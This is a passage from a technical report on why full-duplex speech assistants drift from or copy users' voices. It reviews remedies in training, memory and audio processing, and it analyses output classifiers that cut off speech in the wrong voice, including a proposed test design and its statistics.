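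Kim and colleagues did not measure whether the voices moved towards the user's, and they added no noise. They recorded the assistant on a separate channel and knew which voice the user had, so R would be easy to compute from the same recordings. But the result would be hard to interpret with only one user voice, because an assistant that moved towards it could be copying it or could drift in that direction with everyone. Repeating some of the conversations with a very different user voice would distinguish these explanations. They also ran a set of conversations in which the commercial model GPT-Live-1 played the user, interrupting and making listening noises, and report that their findings largely held.

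### Remedies that shorten the assistant's memory

The pattern across models suggests that drift can occur when the voice sample drops out of a model's context. PersonaPlex takes its voice from a sample at the start of the session, but its context covers only about four minutes, so the sample is presumably lost after that. Its voice drifted fastest from about the fifth minute onwards. MiniCPM-o 4.5 also starts with a voice sample, but it keeps the whole conversation in context, and its voice stayed stable.

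An experiment by Kim and colleagues supports this explanation. Without retraining the models, they removed everything from each model's context except the opening prompt and roughly the last ten seconds. PersonaPlex's similarity between minutes 8 and 10 rose from 0.337 to 0.648. It reached only 0.488 when they kept just the first four positions of the session instead of the whole prompt.

They also developed two remedies that involve training. In the first, a frozen copy of the model acts as a teacher. The teacher restarts every 90 to 150 seconds with a written summary of the conversation so far, so it never reaches the point where its behaviour breaks down. The student processes the same conversation without restarting and learns to match the teacher's predictions. The number of parameters trained is about 0.1% of the number in the main network, and each model is trained on 360 conversations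 of about nine minutes each.

The training objective compares the student's and the teacher's predictions for the words of the answer, their decisions about when to speak, and the hidden states they pass to the part that generates sound. When Kim and colleagues left out the hidden-state comparison, PersonaPlex's voice similarity after 18 to 20 minutes was 0.418 instead of 0.579.

The second remedy adds a compressed memory to this training. The model keeps about the last ten seconds in full and compresses each older second into a single learned token. The opening prompt always stays available to the model. The table compares the resulting speaker similarities. It omits Moshi because Kim and colleagues did not adapt it separately from PersonaPlex, which has the same main network.

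| Version | Minutes | PersonaPlex | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Raon-SpeechChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8–10 | 0.337 | 0.749 | 0.520 |
| Short memory, no training | 8–10 | 0.648 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
| Short memory, no training | 18–20 | 0.642 | 0.776 | 0.784 |
| Training only | 8–10 | 0.531 | 0.782 | 0.768 |
| Training only | 18–20 | 0.158 | 0.552 | 0.148 |
| Training and compressed memory | 8–10 | 0.617 | 0.771 | 0.802 |
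| Training and compressed memory | 18–20 | 0.579 | 0.770 | 0.767 |

Training alone helped for the ten minutes it covered, but the voice collapsed later. With the compressed memory, the voice remained stable for 20 minutes. Discarding the conversation worked at least as well for the voice and required no training. PersonaPlex scored highest when the trained model ran with its compressed memories hidden, reaching 0.683 between minutes 8 and 10 and 0.681 between minutes 18 and 20.

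Forgetting is a drawback because users expect an assistant to remember what they said. Kim and colleagues tested recall by stating a fact at the start of a session and asking about it later. The original MiniCPM-o 4.5 recalled 85% to 87% of the facts, even after ten minutes, while the version with compressed memory recalled far fewer. Forgetting also did not always keep the speech intelligible. After 18 to 20 minutes, the untrained short-memory version of MiniCPM-o 4.5 got 57.1% of words wrong, measured against its own text.

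These results suggest that the conversation history is a source of drift. The history contains the user's voice, which the assistant could be copying, but it also contains the assistant's own earlier speech, where small errors could build up. Shortening the memory removes both, so these experiments can't separate their effects. Researchers could separate them by replaying the same conversations with only the user's older speech replaced by silence. If the drift continued unchanged, the user's older speech would not be the cause.

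### Drift with no user to copy

In one recent system, the voice can drift even though it cannot copy the user's. NVIDIA's *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) describes a full-duplex model that processes the user's audio directly but produces its answer as text, which a separate decoder turns into speech. The decoder takes its voice from a three-second sample and receives text and timing signals, but none of the user's audio.

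NVIDIA tested the decoder by itself over four consecutive turns. For voices outside its training data, speaker similarity to the sample fell from 0.757 in the first turn to 0.685 in the fourth, but for voices in the training data it fell only from 0.785 to 0.778. NVIDIA concludes that the drift comes mainly from imitating an unfamiliar voice from a short sample, rather than from running the decoder continuously.

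No user took part in this test, so the loss of 0.072 is entirely drift. Moshi lost about as much (0.082) between the second and seventh minutes, although the two figures come from different tests and are only roughly comparable. The size of a loss therefore can't show whether an assistant is copying anyone's voice.

The decoder would have looked stable in a test that scored only the words and the clarity of the speech, and the change would have been missed. Over the same four turns, the word error rate with unfamiliar voices rose from 2.00% to 2.20%, and an automatic rating of sound quality fell from 4.380 to 4.376.

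### What current noise benchmarks score

*TELEVAL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of acoustic conditions among the benchmarks discussed here. It has more than 40,000 test items, aimed mainly at spoken Chinese, and includes questions under 11 acoustic conditions. Some conditions add sound to the speech, such as reverberation, a babble of voices or several competing speakers. Others damage the signal, for example through packet loss, filtering or a speaker who is too far from the microphone.

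For the noisy questions, Li and colleagues check whether the answer contains an acceptable reference phrase. Elsewhere in the benchmark, they also use an automatic tool to rate the audio quality of the answers, a speech recogniser to check that the spoken answer matches the model's text, and a classifier to judge whether the emotion in the voice is suitable. An assistant could get full marks on all three of these audio measures while answering every question in the user's own voice.

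Li and colleagues compare TELEVAL with seven other benchmarks and count only three of them as testing acoustic robustness: VoiceBench, WildSpeech-Bench and ADU-Bench. Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5, which they don't list, belongs in the same group. The table covers the four benchmarks that this report describes in the most detail.

| Benchmark | What the user's audio contains | What the benchmark scores |
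|---|---|---|
| TELEVAL | 11 conditions, including babble, reverberation, distance and packet loss | Words; for some tasks also sound quality, match with the text, and emotion |
| WildSpeech-Bench | Background noise and background voices | Quality of the response |
| Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5 | Another speaker, 15 decibels quieter, muffled and with an echo | Reaction, judged from transcripts; also speed, pitch and loudness |
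| VoiceBench | Different speakers and surroundings | Correctness, helpfulness and safety of the answer |

Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5 comes closest to measuring the voice because it measures pitch, and a sudden change in pitch can be a sign that a different voice is speaking. But an assistant can also raise its pitch while keeping the same voice, as the benchmark's results for GPT-4o show.

Developers' own reports don't fill this gap. NVIDIA acknowledges that VoiceChat is less robust in strong noise or reverberation, particularly when other people are talking in the background, but reports no measurements of the assistant's voice under those conditions. The omission matters little for VoiceChat because the user's voice cannot reach its speech decoder, though it would matter more for a model like Moshi.

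Synthetic test speech is another problem because it can lack background noise and cross-talk. OpenAI acknowledged this limitation of its own tests in the GPT-4o system card, and it applies to much of the later work too. For example, the simulated user in the ten-minute conversations never coughed or raised its voice over traffic.

Another test in the same card came close to the right set-up. To check that GPT-4o treats people with different accents equally well, OpenAI fixed the assistant's voice to a preset called "shimmer" and asked the same kinds of question in different user voices, three of them OpenAI's own system voices and 27 from speakers in a wide range of countries. It scored whether the answers were accurate and whether the model refused when it should. OpenAI could have used the same recordings to check whether the assistant's voice changed with the user's.

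### A test that would settle the question

The missing experiment is to ask an assistant the same questions in many people's voices, with and without noise, and measure whose voice it answers in. It should begin with open models such as Moshi, PersonaPlex and MiniCPM-o 4.5. With a commercial assistant, a safeguard may cut off an answer in the wrong voice before researchers can record it, so they would also have to count interrupted answers.

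Suppose the researchers record 100 people, each reading 30 short questions in a quiet room. That gives 3,000 questions. Before each question, they play the model two clear turns from the same person, because a model can copy only a voice it has heard. They then present the question in six versions:

| Version of the final turn | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Clean and complete | How often the model copies without noise |
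| Car or café noise at 20 decibels | Mild noise |
| The same noise at 10 decibels | Moderate noise |
| The same noise at 0 decibels | Noise as strong as the speech |
| Clean, but cut off halfway | Whether missing words are enough by themselves |
| Noise with no speech | The kind of message in OpenAI's 2024 footnote |

Each noisy question is made from the same recording as the clean one, so differences between speakers can't explain a difference in the answers. The cut-off version separates the effect of noise from the effect of an unfinished sentence, one of the possible causes discussed earlier. Tests with packet loss and an overloaded microphone would also be useful, as would a smaller set of recordings from real cars and cafés, where people raise their voices in a way that adding noise to a recording can't reproduce.

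The software would cut each answer into three-second pieces and flag any piece that sounds closer to the user than to the preset voice. For each flagged piece, it would compute R for all 100 people. If the voice had merely drifted, the actual user would rank first about once in 100 times. If the model produced 60 flagged answers at 0 decibels, the actual user would rank first by chance in fewer than one of them on average, so even ten such cases would be strong evidence of copying. If there were none, the noise would have made the voice unstable without making it copy anyone.

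Human listeners should check the flagged answers, because the software will raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1.3% of answers, the share that was closer to the other speaker in the Moshi test, it would flag 39 out of 3,000 even if no copying occurred. Listeners would hear each flagged answer along with clean samples of the user, the preset voice and a stranger, and say which voice it most resembles. They should not know how noisy the question was. With six versions of each question, they would have about 230 answers to judge at that rate, which is manageable.

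The researchers also need to know how many copies the software misses. They could use a voice-cloning program to replace a few seconds of some answers with the same words in the user's voice, then mix these with unaltered answers. The share of planted copies that the software finds is an estimate of how well it would find real ones. This would work better than listening to a random sample of unflagged answers, since real copies may be too rare to turn up in it.

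### How many answers the test needs

If copying is rare, the model may not do it once in 3,000 answers. That would not show that it never happens. Suppose the true chance of copying is p in each answer and the answers are independent. The chance of seeing no copies in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

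For 3,000 answers, p is about 0.1%, so if the software found no copying, we could say with 95% confidence that it happens in at most about one answer in 1,000. If the software found only 90% of the planted copies, that limit would rise to about 0.11%.

This bound is loose for a popular product, because an assistant that gives a million answers a day could copy its users' voices up to 1,000 times a day and stay within it. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would require testing about 30,000 answers.

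Comparing noisy and clean questions also takes many answers if the effect is small. If noise raised the rate from 0.1% to 1%, the researchers would expect about three copies in the clean version and 30 in the noisy one, a clear difference. If noise only doubled the rate to 0.2%, they would expect about three and six, a difference that could easily arise by chance. They would need about 23,500 answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that doubling.

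The number of people matters as well as the number of answers. A model might copy only certain voices, perhaps those that already resemble its preset voice. If 5% of people had a voice the model would copy, a test with 30 people would have a 21% chance of including none of them, however many questions each person asked. With 100 people, the chance drops to 0.6%. Answers to the same person are also not fully independent, so the statistical analysis should treat each person's answers as a group. Kim and colleagues grouped their data by conversation in this way when they estimated their margins of error.

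The basic version of the experiment requires relatively little generated speech. If answers average ten seconds, 3,000 answers to each of six versions total 50 hours, half of what Défossez and colleagues generated for their consistency test in 2024.

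## Training and input processing that keep the assistant in its own voice

Developers can try to prevent copying before anyone runs such an experiment, either by changing how they train the model or by cleaning the audio it receives. No one has published measurements showing that any of these methods reduces copying, so the case for several of them relies on reasoning about how they work.

### Example answers in the preset voice

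After GPT-4o had learned from a large general collection of data, OpenAI trained it further on conversations with ideal answers, a stage called post-training. OpenAI's main training measure against voice copying was to use the voice sample in the system message as the base voice for every ideal answer in this stage's audio data.

Suppose the system message contains a sample v of a preset voice, and a man from Glasgow asks a question, u. The example answer a has the right words in the preset voice. Training of this kind normally minimises

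L = −Σ log p(a_t | v, u, a₁, …, a_{t−1}),

which raises the probability of each audio token in that answer. The same words in the Glaswegian's voice would be different tokens, so their probability falls. If the next example has a sample of another preset voice, the voice of the answer changes with it. If only the user changes, it stays the same. After enough examples, the model should take its voice from v and ignore the voice in u.

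OpenAI also used a diverse set of users' voices in post-training to make the model behave the same way for everyone. This variety should also discourage copying, because a model trained on a handful of users might learn to ignore only those voices.

Using a voice sample lets one model offer several preset voices. But the user's message is also a recording in the model's context, so the model has to distinguish the two by position or by the markers around them. That might be harder when the message is garbled or nearly empty, though OpenAI has published no test of this. Moshi avoids this possible weakness by using a single fixed voice.

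Roy and colleagues taught PersonaPlex a similar rule with far more voices. They collected 26,296 voice samples and reserved 2,630 of them for testing. They left the voice sample out of the training objective, so the model learned to use the sample without learning to predict it. This approach suits a product that must speak in any voice a customer supplies. A developer with six preset voices doesn't need a model that can imitate any voice, and may be safer without one.

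OpenAI doesn't report how often its model copied users' voices before and after training, and the model still did so afterward. The closest measurement is Moshi's consistency test, which added no noise. Producing the answers for training takes the most work, because recorded conversations contain many people's voices. *D2* (2026), a paper on turning turn-based speech models into full-duplex ones, reduces this work by taking existing dialogue collections and replacing the model's answers with new speech in one consistent voice from Kokoro, a text-to-speech program.

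### Fine-tuning that loosens the voice

A business can fine-tune an open model to give its assistant a custom voice. Chen did this with Qwen3-Omni and found that the model could fail to keep the new voice when users spoke their questions instead of typing them.

Chen trained the Talker, the part of Qwen3-Omni that generates speech, with LoRA. This method leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small add-on, which here had 6.3 million parameters. The training data were recordings of two women reading sentences aloud, one Chinese and one English-speaking, with about 23 minutes of each. Chen then asked the model 20 questions in each language, both as text and as speech. The original model had synthesised the spoken questions in one of its preset voices.

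Answers to text questions in both languages and to spoken Chinese questions had a speaker similarity of 0.98 to the intended speaker. Spoken English questions made the voice drift, and similarity to the English voice's own answers to text questions fell from 0.995 to 0.81. Most of the drifted answers were in the Chinese woman's voice, with a similarity of 0.97 to her recordings. The original model kept its preset voice Aiden almost perfectly steady on the same questions (0.994 for speech, 0.993 for text), so the fine-tuning caused the drift. The fine-tuning also turned Aiden and another preset voice, Chelsie, into the new voices.

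Chen suspected that training on one speaker per language had tied the voice to the language. In such data, the language of the prompt predicts the voice as well as the speaker label does, so training does little to make the model rely on the label. To test this, Chen trained further versions with more speakers, running each set-up three times. In some versions, half of the training examples also included spoken user turns in the same language as the answer. The similarity scores in the table compare the English voices with real recordings of the same speakers. Real recordings of one person score between 0.953 and 0.970.

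| Speakers per language | Same-language spoken turns | English voices |
|---|---|---|
| One woman | No | Drift in every run; 59 of 60 answers to spoken questions closest to the Chinese woman |
| One woman | Yes | Drift also with text questions (0.896) and when reading aloud (0.885) |
| One woman, one man | No | Woman's voice drifts on spoken questions (0.864) |
| One woman, one man | Yes | Woman's voice holds on spoken questions (0.988) |
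| Two women, two men, 200 steps each | No | Both women's voices drift on spoken questions (0.804 for the original speaker) |
| Two women, two men, 400 steps each | No | All voices hold on spoken questions (0.983) |

Training on the same spoken turns corrected the voice when each language had a male and a female speaker, but when there was only one speaker, the drift spread to text questions. Training the one-speaker version for longer didn't help, and training it four times as long made the speech much less accurate. In an earlier attempt, Chen paired 200 spoken turns with answers at random across languages, and the English answers then switched between the two voices in every condition.

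Chen recommends at least two speakers of each gender per language, each trained for the full number of steps. Where that is impossible, Chen recommends same-language spoken turns. The table suggests that this second option has a limit, since it would have made things worse for a developer with only one speaker per language. Nobody has tested one speaker recorded in both languages, the natural choice for a company with one brand voice.

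The language explanation is also incomplete because it doesn't explain why English prompts called up the English voice but spoken English questions didn't. Perhaps spoken questions differ so much from the text prompts used in training that the Talker falls back on the other voice. The Chinese voices stayed consistent in every run, and the men's voices were steadier than the women's. But the men's and women's voices started from different presets, so Chen can't tell whether gender or the preset made the difference.

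The drift was probably not copying, because in one set-up the English voice drifted even with text questions, which gave the model no user's voice to copy. A small doubt remains because the speaker-recognition network could barely tell the Chinese woman from Chelsie. If the spoken questions had been in Chelsie's voice, a drift towards the Chinese woman would have looked much like copying. Asking the questions in several very different voices would remove that doubt.

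Chen didn't vary the noise. But if a change from typed to clearly spoken questions can shift the voice of a fine-tuned model, noisy speech might shift it more, because it is even further from the training examples. This would be easy to check, because the model is open and the test needs only 20 questions. For the fine-tuning, two and a half minutes of speech per speaker were enough to establish a voice, and training fits on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

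### Rewards that disturb the voice

Training with rewards can affect an assistant's voice even when the rewards are for something else. WavAlign used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score four spoken answers to each question.

Every token in an answer shares the same score. If an answer scores well because its facts are right, training also reinforces all of its speech tokens, including any in which the voice wavered. Chen and colleagues found that the updates for text and speech were almost unrelated, and that the text received most of the training signal. The speech tokens got small, mostly random updates, which can add up over a long answer and disturb its rhythm and timbre.

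WavAlign's objective combines text-only rewards with continued training on example answers:

L = (1 − λ) · L_examples + λ · L_reward(text only).

The weight λ moves towards zero when all four answers get the same score, because the model can't learn anything from comparing them. It rises when the scores differ widely and at least one answer is good, but never above 0.8, so the example answers always count for at least a fifth.

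The table shows two open models' scores on VStyle, a benchmark of expressive speech. "Preference pairs" means training on pairs of better and worse answers collected in advance.

| Training | VITA-Audio | Kimi-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.55 | 2.56 |
| Example answers only | 2.59 | 2.71 |
| Preference pairs, all tokens | 1.22 | 1.70 |
| Rewards, all tokens | 2.43 | 2.65 |
| WavAlign | 2.91 | 2.90 |

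Training on preference pairs did serious damage when it applied to all tokens. Training with rewards on all tokens did much less damage, slightly lowering one model's score and raising the other's. The risk therefore depends heavily on the training method.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the VStyle answers, which could favour a model trained on its scores. A blind comparison by human raters reduces this concern. Across 80 pairs of answers, the raters found WavAlign's version of VITA-Audio more natural in 66.2% of cases and the original more natural in 20.0%. Naturalness included timbre, but neither test varied the noise or checked whether the model still sounded like the same person. The example answers can preserve only the voice they contain, so an assistant would need examples in its preset voice.

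### Noisy questions with clean answers

If unfamiliar input makes a model more likely to drift from its preset voice, developers can make noisy input familiar by adding noise to the user's side of the training conversations and leaving the example answers clean. In the training objective, a noisy version of the question replaces u, while the answer a stays the same. The model then learns to give the same answer in the same voice whether or not the question is noisy.

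The training answers have to be clean because models reproduce faults in them. Chen found an example by accident when a common software library incorrectly encoded the last 80 milliseconds of recordings, which put a short burst of noise at the end of about half the training answers. After fine-tuning, about half of the model's sentences also ended in a burst, compared with fewer than 1% when the training answers were encoded correctly.

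Developers differ in how much they degrade the training audio, so saying that a model was trained "with noise" can mean very different things. NVIDIA adds recorded noise to half of VoiceChat's examples in the final training stage, at signal-to-noise ratios from −30 to 60 decibels. It also simulates room echo in 80% of examples, the tonal effects of different microphones in 60% and codec damage in 10%. If NVIDIA applies these independently, fewer than 4% of the examples have none of the four. *CharDuplex* (2026), which describes a full-duplex model that plays consistent characters, also adds noise to the user's audio half the time, but at ratios spread evenly from 0 to 60 decibels. Only about one example in 12 therefore has added noise at a ratio below 10 decibels, as might occur when a user is driving on a motorway.

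Other training recipes are harder to compare. *D2* adds environmental noise and channel distortion to half of its dialogue sequences. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes in noise from a set of 10,000 clips and hides parts of the user's speech features so that the model can't depend on any one of them.

*Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) adds the sounds of fans, offices, doors, typing and chair movements to its training conversations. It trains only the components that listen and decide whether to start or stop talking. The response generator stays fixed, so the noise training can't damage it. This approach also suits the cases in OpenAI's footnote, where the best response to a cough or a scrap of road noise may be to say nothing. A model doesn't learn to stay silent from training on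 complete questions with added noise.

*IRAF* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that noise training works. It compares three versions of one full-duplex model: one trained on clean speech, one trained on speech mixed with other people's voices and background noise, and one with an added gate. The gate turns the user's audio up or down in each 80-millisecond slice, depending on whether the right person seems to be speaking. The table gives results, in per cent, for conversations with several turns. An answer counts as successful if it begins within 1.5 seconds of when the user stops speaking.

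| Version | Successful answers, other voices | Successful answers, other voices and noise | Stops when interrupted, other voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training | 13.9 | 9.8 | 42.7 |
| Noisy training | 69.2 | 56.0 | 99.0 |
| Noisy training and gate | 91.0 | 69.2 | 99.8 |

The model trained on clean audio was almost unusable when other people were talking. Training on noisy audio helped a great deal, and the gate helped further. These results show better turn-taking, which matters because confusion about turns is one possible cause of copying. However, Zhong and colleagues did not check which voice the model answered in. Its language model was also small, at 1.1 billion parameters, and a larger one might cope better without noisy training.

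The gate needs a speaker embedding of the user, so a new user would have to provide a voice sample or a clear first turn. It passes on only one number per slice, between 0 and 2, so it doesn't give the model a new description of the user's voice. But it can double the strength of the user's audio while suppressing everyone else's. This should make an assistant less likely to copy a passenger, but may do nothing to stop it from copying the main user.

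### Cleaning the audio before the model hears it

Echo cancellation removes the assistant's own voice from the microphone signal. The device knows what it has just played, so it can estimate how that sound reaches the microphone and subtract it. In the simplest version,

e_t = m_t − Σ h_k x_{t−k},

where m is the microphone signal, x the sound from the loudspeaker and e what remains. Each h_k is the estimated strength of the echo after a delay of k samples. If someone moves the phone, the estimates become wrong until the system adapts, and some of the assistant's voice gets through.

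*A Small-footprint Acoustic Echo Cancellation Solution for Mobile Full-Duplex Speech Interactions* (Jiang and Tian, 2025) describes a neural network for echo cancellation that is small enough to run on a phone. Jiang and Tian adjust the network's output separately for detecting speech and for recognising words, and report significant improvements in both. If copying happens because two voices mix in one channel, echo cancellation is the most direct remedy short of headphones. It would not remove a passenger's voice or a cough, because neither comes from the loudspeaker.

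Noise suppression is meant to remove everything except speech, but it can also remove part of the speech. *When De-noising Hurts* (2025) tested speech recognisers on medical recordings before and after denoising. Even on the original recordings, denoising raised every recogniser's error rate, by 1.32 to 3.19 percentage points. The increase was far larger in some kinds of noise, and Gemini's error rate rose above 50%. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) explains that enhancement introduces its own distortions. Modern recognisers already cope well with noise, so these distortions can reduce their accuracy more than the noise did.

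These results are for speech recognisers, and a speech-to-speech model might react differently. But they suggest that adding noise suppression to prevent copying could cause more of it. If a denoiser removes a quiet or distant voice as noise, a full question reaches the assistant as a nearly empty message, which is the kind of input OpenAI associated with copying.

A perfect denoiser might make the assistant copy the user's voice less often but more convincingly, because it would give the model a clearer sample of that voice. Disguising the user's voice before it enters the model would avoid this, but in earlier tests it made the answers worse.

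It might be safer to leave the audio unchanged and discard messages that contain no speech. In NVIDIA's VoiceChat, a small recogniser transcribes the user while the main model processes the audio, and rules based on that transcript can force the model to start or stop speaking when it mishandles turn-taking. A similar rule could keep the assistant silent after a cough, which produces no words. The rule would have to allow for soft or unclear speech, or the assistant would ignore some users altogether.

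### Erasing particular voices

Developers could also try to remove a model's ability to reproduce certain people's voices. Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues tested this in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (2026), using StyleTTS2, a text-to-speech system that can clone a voice from a short recording.

Researchers divided speakers into people the system should forget and people it should still be able to imitate. During training, they replaced half of the reference recordings with recordings of people from the first group, but kept a voice from the second group as the target. This taught the system to respond to a forgotten person's recording in someone else's voice. A stronger version also pushed the output away from the forgotten voices.

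The table shows speaker similarity between the reference recording and the output. Before training, the speakers to be forgotten scored 0.88. Substituting another person's recording lowered the score to about 0.63, which is roughly what successful erasure should achieve.

| People to forget | Version | Similarity, other people | Similarity, forgotten people | Word errors for forgotten people, % |
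|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic | 0.88 | 0.77 | 3.0 |
| 1 | Stronger | 0.87 | 0.48 | 7.9 |
| 15 | Basic | 0.87 | 0.74 | 2.9 |
| 15 | Stronger | 0.85 | 0.71 | 3.9 |
| 100 | Basic | 0.83 | 0.81 | 2.9 |
| 100 | Stronger | 0.78 | 0.72 | 5.3 |

The stronger version erased one person's voice thoroughly, but the speech it produced from that person's recordings had more errors and sounded less natural. With 15 people, the voices were only partly erased. With 100, the basic version imitated the people it should have forgotten almost as well as it imitated everyone else. Lertpetchpun and colleagues think the voices crowd together, so pushing the output away from one forgotten person moves it towards another.

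This method suits voice assistants poorly because the developer must collect recordings, before training, from everyone whose voice the model should forget, and new users may appear at any time. A popular product has millions of users, and the method already has difficulty with 100. It could still protect a few people at special risk of impersonation, such as politicians or well-known actors. Voices outside the training data were somewhat easier to erase, which helps a little because most users' voices would be new to the model. None of these tests involved conversation or noise.

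Lertpetchpun and colleagues also mention a concurrent method that suppresses a voice while the system is generating speech, without retraining the system. An assistant could in principle use this method to avoid the user's voice, taking the user's first clear turn as the sample. But if the user's voice resembled the preset voice, the assistant would also have to move away from the voice it is supposed to keep.

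## Detecting a wrong voice while the assistant is speaking

OpenAI's first safeguard against GPT-4o speaking in the wrong voice is training, and its second is a classifier that cuts off such speech. The classifier examines the assistant's speech, not the user's, so noise around the user shouldn't affect it unless the model reproduces that noise in its answer.

### How an output check works

OpenAI calls its program a "standalone output classifier" and has not published how it works inside. A check based on speaker embeddings would repeat these steps:

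1. Take the last W seconds of the assistant's speech, leaving out silence.
2. Compute their speaker embedding, e.
3. Calculate the speaker similarity cos(e, p), where p is the embedding of the preset voice.
4. If the result is at or above a threshold, keep playing. If it is below, stop.

OpenAI first says that the classifier in the third step looks for a voice that is not on the "approved list", then says that it blocks speech that doesn't match the chosen preset voice. The second rule is stricter because it also blocks a switch from one preset voice to another. OpenAI's tests included samples of other system voices, which suggests that it used the stricter rule.

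### The choice of window length

A short window gives a fast but unreliable verdict. OpenAI hasn't published its window length or threshold, so the table below rests on invented numbers. Suppose speech in the preset voice has an average similarity of 0.70 to the reference, copied speech averages 0.10, and the threshold is halfway between them, at 0.40. Suppose also that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.20/√W. The chance of a wrong verdict on one window is then

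Φ(−0.30 / (0.20/√W)) = Φ(−1.5√W),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The last column assumes that each window starts where the previous one ends.

| Window | Wrong verdicts per window | False alarms in five minutes of normal speech | Copied speech before a window contains nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 14% | 87 | 0.5–1 s |
| 1 s | 6.7% | 20 | 1–2 s |
| 2 s | 1.7% | 2.5 | 2–4 s |
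| 3 s | 0.47% | 0.5 | 3–6 s |
| 5 s | 0.04% | 0.02 | 5–10 s |

The error rate for three seconds is close to that of a real system. *Alania-2* (2026) describes Turkish text-to-speech software that compares voices before it lets anyone make a high-quality clone. In a test with recordings of 13 people, the software's threshold led it to reject 0.5% of genuine speakers and accept 0.45% of impostors. The 0.5% must be an estimate, because there were only 84 same-speaker pairs and a single error would have been 1.2%.

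Even an error rate of 0.5% is too high for a check that runs a hundred times in a conversation. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would cut false alarms on three-second windows to about 0.005%, but the share of copied windows that pass would rise to 10%. That may be acceptable, because a copied sentence usually fills more than one window. After a miss, the user would hear the wrong voice for a few more seconds, whereas a false alarm could end the whole conversation.

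A developer could also hold back the audio until the check finishes. A three-second hold would make GPT-4o take about ten times as long to respond. The delay would matter less for a model that generates speech faster than the speech is played, because a reserve of checked audio would build up during a long answer. Moshi generates its speech in step with the conversation, so it can't build up a reserve.

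Short replies are a separate problem because they contain too little speech for a reliable speaker embedding. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) advertises an assistant that says "mhmm" or "yeah" while the user is talking. A check could combine several of these sounds, but then a single "yeah" in the user's voice would hardly change the score.

### OpenAI's figures from 2024

Two measures describe how well a classifier works. If TP is the number of wrong voices it catches, FP the number of correct voices it stops and FN the number of wrong voices it misses, then

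precision = TP / (TP + FP) and recall = TP / (TP + FN).

OpenAI reports a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1.0 in English, and 0.95 and 1.0 in other languages. It also says its system catches "100% of meaningful deviations" from the system voice in internal tests. These tests used other system voices, clips in which the model spoke in a voice from its prompt, and various recordings of people.

OpenAI concludes that the remaining risk is minimal, but it doesn't publish enough information to check this. It doesn't give the size of the test set. Even if the classifier caught all of 100 wrong voices, its true miss rate could be as high as 3%, by the same 3/n rule used for rare copying. OpenAI also doesn't say how many of its samples were copies made by the model itself. A stranger's voice may be easier to catch than a voice that shifts halfway towards the user's. It also doesn't define a "meaningful"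 deviation, so a slip of one or two words might not count.

The noise conditions and the delay between the first wrong sound and the block are also missing. A system with a recall of 1.0 could stop every copy after half a second or after five seconds, and users would experience those delays very differently.

The 0.95 figure for other languages is an average over roughly the 20 most widely spoken, and OpenAI warns that performance varies between them. It had already found differences between languages in its "speaker match classifier" in red-teaming data. A user of a less widely spoken language therefore can't infer much from the average.

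### False alarms when copying is rare

A precision of 0.96 means that 96 of every 100 stopped conversations had a wrong voice, but only if wrong voices are as common in real use as in the test set. The classifier caught every wrong voice in the test set. If half the test samples had a wrong voice, it must also have stopped about 4.2 of every 100 normal samples, because 100 / 104.2 = 0.96.

If the assistant copied its user in one conversation out of 10,000, the classifier would stop that one, but it would also stop 4.2% of the other 9,999, or about 417. Only about one stop in 418 would be justified. For other languages, where the precision is 0.95, there would be about 526 false stops for each true one.

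The result depends heavily on the assumed test set. If π is the share of wrong voices in it, P the precision and recall is 1, the false-alarm rate is

f = π / (1 − π) × (1 − P) / P.

| Wrong voices in the test set | False-alarm rate at a precision of 0.96 | False stops per true stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46% | 46 |
| 50% | 4.2% | 417 |
| 90% | 37.5% | 3,750 |

The real share of normal conversations cut off was probably below 4.2%, since OpenAI is unlikely to have released a product that cut off one in 24. The normal samples in the test may have been unusually hard, or wrong voices may have made up a small part of the set. OpenAI could also have used a different threshold in the product.

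But some conditions in real use would raise the rate. A long conversation gives the check more chances to fail, and expressive speech can shift a speaker embedding even when the speaker hasn't changed. OpenAI has since advertised that gpt-realtime can follow instructions such as "speak empathetically in a French accent", and a classifier might label the result as another person. It is also unknown how often copying happens in real use. If it happened in one conversation in 1,000, the 417 would fall to about 42.

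### A detector that needs no reference voice

In *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech* (April 2026), Huang, Kim and colleagues describe a detector for what they call speaker drift, a gradual change of voice within one piece of synthetic speech. They divide a recording into three equal parts, compute an embedding for each, and calculate the similarity between the first and second parts and between the second and third. They then give these two numbers to a language model and ask whether the speaker changed.

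The test used 128 synthetic samples of 9 to 40 seconds, half of them with voice drift. In 32 samples the voice changed abruptly, and in another 32 one voice faded out while another faded in. The 64 samples without drift included 32 deliberately difficult ones, in which the same speaker talked slightly faster or over faint noise.

GPT-4o, here used only to judge the numbers, did best. It was right 89.5% of the time and had an F1 score of 90.7%. F1 combines precision and recall as

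F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The other four language models scored between 72.7% and 88.2%. A simple rule that reported drift whenever either similarity fell below 0.90 scored 62%.

That rule is a weak baseline. Half the samples contain drift, so a detector that labelled every sample as drift would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 67%. The language model receives only two numbers, so a better-placed threshold might do about as well without the delay of running the model.

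GPT-4o's two scores also imply that almost all its errors were false alarms. On a balanced set of this size, both scores are possible only if it caught nearly all the drift and wrongly flagged about one normal sample in five. In a product where copying occurs in one conversation out of 10,000, that rate would produce about 2,000 false alarms for each true one.

Huang and colleagues also offer a theoretical bound for a threshold rule:

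P(error) ≤ 4 exp(−Δ² / 2σ²).

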